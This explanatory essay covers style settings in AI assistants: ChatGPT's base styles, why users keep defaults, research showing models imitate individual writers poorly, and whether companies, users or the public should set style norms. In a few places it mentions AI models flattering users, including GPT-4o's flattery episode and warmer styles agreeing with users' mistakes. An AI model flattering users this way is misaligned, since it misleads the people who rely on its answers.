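ChatGPT's four main controls include personality settings, which OpenAI calls "base styles", and the finer adjustments that work alongside them, described in OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*. Users can also write standing requests in their own words, within the limits given in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*.

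| Control | What the user can set | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Base style | Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient or Cynical | May not apply to emails and other drafts |
| Characteristics | More or less warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists | Nothing on dialect, vocabulary or sentence length |
| Custom instructions | Any request that applies to all chats | 1,500 characters on the two cheapest plans, 5,000 on the others |
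| Memory | Preferences saved from earlier chats | Can override the base style |

OpenAI changes the menu often. According to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025), it added three of the base styles in November 2025 and the characteristics a month later, when some users were complaining about the tone of GPT-5.2. Tom's Guide's *I changed ChatGPT's personality and it's 10x more useful now* lists an earlier menu that still included Nerdy.

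The controls can also conflict. If ChatGPT has saved a memory that someone prefers serious replies, choosing Quirky may have little visible effect. The user's requests during a conversation can change the style too.

Base styles mainly affect how ChatGPT talks to its user, not what it writes for the user to send. OpenAI says that when someone asks for an email, a social media post or a CV, ChatGPT follows the instructions and the context, not necessarily the chosen style. A tenant who picks Cynical would get sarcastic advice about the boiler, but probably the usual polite message to the landlord. This is sensible, since a sarcastic message would be unlikely to help the tenant, but it means that base styles add little variety to the texts other people read.

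OpenAI says a base style changes only how ChatGPT communicates, but its examples also differ in substance. When a user asks whether they are overthinking an unanswered message, the Friendly reply is "Probably", while the Efficient reply is that you can't conclude anything from an hour's silence. Ibrahim and colleagues found that asking for warmth in a system prompt could make a model less accurate.

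Anthropic introduced styles for Claude in November 2024, with presets such as Formal and Concise. Users could also upload samples of their writing for Claude to turn into a custom style. Google's Gemini app lets users save standing instructions, and in August 2025 it began to draw on their past chats too.

### Why people leave the default alone

People tend to keep the option already selected for them. In 2019 Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants. On average, preselecting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). If half of people would choose an option when they had to ask for it, an effect of that size would raise uptake to about three quarters when it was the default. Results varied widely, and two studies found the opposite effect.

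People keep defaults partly because doing so takes no effort, but they may also take a default as a recommendation, or see it as something they already have and would be giving up. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had larger effects when either of the last two reasons applied, and in studies of consumer choices. ChatGPT's menu could easily strengthen the default's effect in the same way, because OpenAI describes the Default style as "clear and neutral", which sounds like a recommendation. None of the 58 studies they analyzed was about the style of an AI model, though, so the effect could be larger or smaller for ChatGPT.

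Little public data shows how often people change ChatGPT's style setting. The Nerdy style accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses. If the other six alternatives on the menu had been equally popular, more than four fifths of responses would still have been in the default style. A change to another ChatGPT menu also suggests that most users keep the default. Before GPT-5, users had to select a reasoning model manually, and Sam Altman reported that fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of Plus subscribers did so each day. Within days of OpenAI making the choice automatic, the shares rose to 7% and 24%. OpenAI also gave people more access to reasoning at the time, so the new default wasn't the only cause.

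Some people also can't describe the style they want. *PersonaMail* describes an email tool and the study that preceded it, in which eight people wrote difficult emails with existing AI tools. Some gave only one word, such as "polite", then found that the model's output didn't match what they meant. One participant always replaced the opening "I hope this message finds you well" with a personal greeting, and wanted the tool to remember this.

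### Whether a model can write like its user

OpenAI's *Customizing ChatGPT* (2025) tells people who use ChatGPT at work that its settings and other tools offer "multiple ways to make ChatGPT sound like you". Researchers have tested a similar approach by giving models samples of a person's writing.

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) collected texts by 400 people. They gave six models five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, and asked the models to write that text in the person's style. Two programs then judged whether the imitation and the original had the same author. On human texts, the programs were right about 90% of the time. The table shows how often they judged GPT-4o's imitations to be by the same author as the original, and how often they did so for texts it wrote from the summary alone.

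| Type of text | With five samples | With only the summary |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95% | 93% |
| Work emails | 96% | 85% |
| Forum posts | 64% | 57% |
| Blogs | 19% | 8% |

The high scores for news and email are weak evidence of imitation, because GPT-4o scored nearly as high without samples of the person's writing. The programs may have been recognising the subject or the format. Blogs are a better test, and there the samples more than doubled the success rate, but only to one in five. Giving the models ten samples instead of two made little difference.

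Newer models also do badly at imitating individual writers. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) selected 100 Amazon reviewers with very consistent styles. They gave six models three reviews by each person and asked for a review of a different kind of product. They counted an imitation as a success if it was close enough to the person's reviews to pass a cut-off for telling whether two texts have the same author.

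| Model | Successful imitations |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% |

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With the simpler of two prompts, its reviews matched sentences in the samples word for word 743 times, whereas the reviewers' own texts matched one another only 58 times. A prompt with an instruction not to copy reduced the figure only to 690. By contrast, the other models mostly reused people's favourite phrases less than the people did themselves. Most models also did better with the more consistent reviewers, so they would probably do worse with typical users.

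*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) shows what style a model writes in when it fails to imitate someone. Sawant had Qwen 3, an open model, imitate 50 bloggers and scored how similar the styles of different sets of posts were.

| Posts compared | Similarity of style |
|---|---|
| Two sets by the same blogger | 0.76 |
| Sets by two different bloggers | 0.63 |
| A blogger's posts and the imitations of them | about 0.50 |
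| Imitations of two different bloggers | 0.86 |

A program could usually match imitations that had the same target, so the model was adapting to each blogger. But the imitations resembled one another far more than they resembled any blogger's own writing. Users of such an assistant would each get a slightly different version of the model's voice, which adds some variety but doesn't restore the users' own voices. Sawant used a fairly small model and blogs from 1999 to 2004, so the exact scores may not apply to today's assistants.

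Sawant attributes the gap to the model's architecture, but further training can close it. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared imitations of well-known authors by expert writers and by AI models. When the models were only prompted, readers with creative writing degrees preferred the experts' versions. After ChatGPT was fine-tuned on each author's complete works, such readers favoured its text for fidelity to the author's style, with an odds ratio of about 8.

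The fine-tuned text had fewer clichés and other signs of AI, which explains much of the reversal. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same change of preference among expert readers. But few people have published enough to train a model on, and Wang and colleagues consider a separate model for each user too costly.

### Sounding like yourself and feeling that you do

People can also edit the model's draft until it sounds like them, but they may stop too early. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people write texts in which personal style matters, such as wedding vows and apologies. Participants wrote some texts alone and edited a model's draft for others. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's style, but the results were still closer to the model's style, and to other people's edited drafts, than to the person's unaided writing.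 Yet participants thought the edited drafts represented their style just as well as the texts they had written alone. They were working with invented details, and might have edited real wedding vows more thoroughly.

Personalised suggestions may widen this gap between feeling and fact. In *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), 176 people wrote an email alone, and a proposal and a cover letter with one-sentence AI suggestions, in varying order. They rated their ownership of the text 0.85 to 1 point lower on a seven-point scale with AI help. A random half got suggestions adapted to a short sample of their writing. This raised their sense of ownership by 0.43 points, but they also took about five percentage points more of their text from the AI. If the suggestions are still mostly in the model's voice, as Sawant's results imply, personalisation could make people's writing more alike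 while making it feel more personal.

Better tools can at least reduce the effort. *PersonaMail* has users describe the recipient and the situation rather than a tone, and saves their answers and edits for later emails. In a test with 16 people, the first email took about ten minutes to prepare, compared with six using an ordinary chatbot. Later emails took nine minutes in total, compared with 15. Participants also rated PersonaMail's first drafts higher, at 5.8 out of 7 against 4.3. But everyone used the chatbot first, and the later emails were on similar themes, so practice may account for some of the time saved. The researchers didn't measure whether different users' emails became more varied.

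### Several uniform styles instead of one

A preset can add variety without matching anyone's style, as long as it differs from the default and enough people choose it. OpenAI's published examples suggest that the differences between its presets are partly superficial. When a user asks for quick advice before a presentation, the replies in six of the seven base styles recommend breathing, and the Quirky and Candid replies both add that the speaker isn't there to impress the audience. The Efficient reply recommends repeating one core message instead.

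OpenAI chose these examples, so they are only weak evidence. But they are consistent with *Beyond the Hivemind* (2026), which quotes a description of models' personas as "different masks on the same face". The paper's explanation is that training makes a model put safety and usefulness ahead of a persona's quirks.

If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users were spread evenly over its seven base styles, each style would have about 170 million users. Combining the styles with the three levels of each characteristic gives 567 versions, with about two million users each. Most people probably keep the default, so the real spread is much narrower.

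A company that wanted more variety could choose presets for how much they differ from one another. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) treats the choice of personas as this kind of optimisation problem. In an earlier experiment, stories based on plots by ten different AI characters were as varied as stories written without AI help, so a well-chosen set of personas can preserve variety, at least in ideas.

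### One default or a choice for each user

A single default makes a company easier to hold to account. When everyone gets the same style, many people can notice the same fault, as they did when GPT-4o began to flatter its users, and the company can correct it for everyone at once. If each user had a privately adjusted assistant, flattery might look like one user's preference. A plain shared style also needs no setup and is easy to read, which helps people who are busy or reading in a second language.

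A shared default mainly disadvantages people who write differently from it, such as the Indian writers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. A company can make its default style clearer or kinder, but it can't choose one that is equally close to how everyone writes.

User settings handle disagreement better than a shared default does. No single default could have pleased both the people who missed GPT-4o's warmth and those who found it cloying. But settings help only the people who use them, and people whose preferences are furthest from the default have the most to explain. Users may also choose a voice that serves them badly, such as a warmer one that makes the model agree with their mistakes, so companies should test each setting for accuracy as well as tone.

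Readers also have no say in these settings. A teacher marking thirty similar essays can't change the students' settings, and each student may be happy with the default.

### An assistant that mirrors its user

Since people rarely change a default, a company could preserve variety by having its assistant learn each person's style by default. In the simulations in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, fully personalised assistants preserved nearly all of the variety. Companies are moving in this direction. OpenAI, in its current Model Spec, tells its models to adapt their style to the user, and in May 2025 Google announced suggested replies in Gmail that draw on past emails to match a person's usual tone.

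The main objection for now is that models imitate people poorly, so a few writing samples aren't enough to achieve the simulated result. Better imitation would bring privacy and fraud risks, because an assistant has to store a lot about people to write like them. PersonaMail's records can show whom a user fears or wants to impress, and its researchers warn that this would help a fraudster. OpenAI uses information from custom instructions to improve its models unless users opt out. Gupta and Ishihara studied imitation because criminals could use it to pose as someone the victim trusts, so the models' failures give potential victims some protection.

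Mirroring can also preserve habits that people would rather lose. PersonaMail gives the example of someone who apologises too much to senior colleagues, and whose assistant learns to do the same. A biologist in Kathmandu who wants standard English for a journal doesn't want mirroring at all. An assistant that learns to match how people write might also learn to match what they think, which would be a less obvious form of flattery.

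These objections are weakest when the model is editing, because it can leave a writer's own words alone without storing or imitating anything.

### Norms chosen by the public

A public process could give a say to teachers, recruiters and other readers who have no settings to change. OpenAI and Anthropic have consulted the public on values and could do the same for style. But people disagree, and a panel can choose only among the answers it sees.

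Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured both problems as they apply to values. They surveyed 15,000 people, using representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests, most of which the researchers had edited to express different values. The researchers used these choices to place participants on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from valuing security to valuing self-expression. They then placed 21 models on the same scales by having another model judge the models' answers.

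People's preferences varied widely within every country. The models' English answers were almost all secular and self-expressive, and their range included only 41% of people's scores. The true mismatch may be smaller, because each person answered only 20 of the 60 requests while each model answered all of them, so chance would scatter people's scores more widely than the models'. The models also leaned less strongly toward those values in French, Italian and Portuguese.

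This narrow range limits what developers can learn from raters. When the researchers drew four separate answers from a model, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged across models. When they asked for four answers "that represent diverse values" in a single request, the figure rose to 60%. Models learned to follow each set of values when trained on these more varied answers, but barely did when trained on the separately drawn ones.

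The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The dataset concerns values, but a vote on prose style would have the same weakness. A panel shown only three cheerful boiler messages will choose a cheerful one, even if most members would have preferred the blunt version.

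If the public voted on one default style, many people would get a style they didn't want, even with a good range of options. The public might do better to set principles that every assistant has to follow. One principle could be that a request to fix the grammar should leave dialect words alone, and another that readers' interests justify a plainer style in official letters.

### Competition between distinct voices

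Rival companies could offer assistants with different writing styles. A user who dislikes one assistant can switch to another without persuading its maker or winning a vote, and a company has a reason to serve people its competitors ignore.

Competition can also lead companies to offer similar products, as the economist Harold Hotelling showed in 1929. Suppose users' tastes are spread evenly from 0 (curt) to 10 (gushing), and everyone picks the closer of two assistants. With assistants at 3 and 7, each company gets half the users. If the first company moves from 3 to 6, it becomes the closer choice for everyone below 6.5 and gets 65% of them. Its rival then has a reason to move too, and both end up at 5. Presets weaken this argument because one company can offer several voices, but the two defaults could still converge.

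So far, different companies' models differ more in wording than in the ideas they suggest. Competition for users may also reward flattery if people prefer the assistant that praises them. Switching is hardest for employees whose company has bought a single assistant, and for people whose assistant has adapted to their preferences over years, unless they can transfer those preferences to another assistant.
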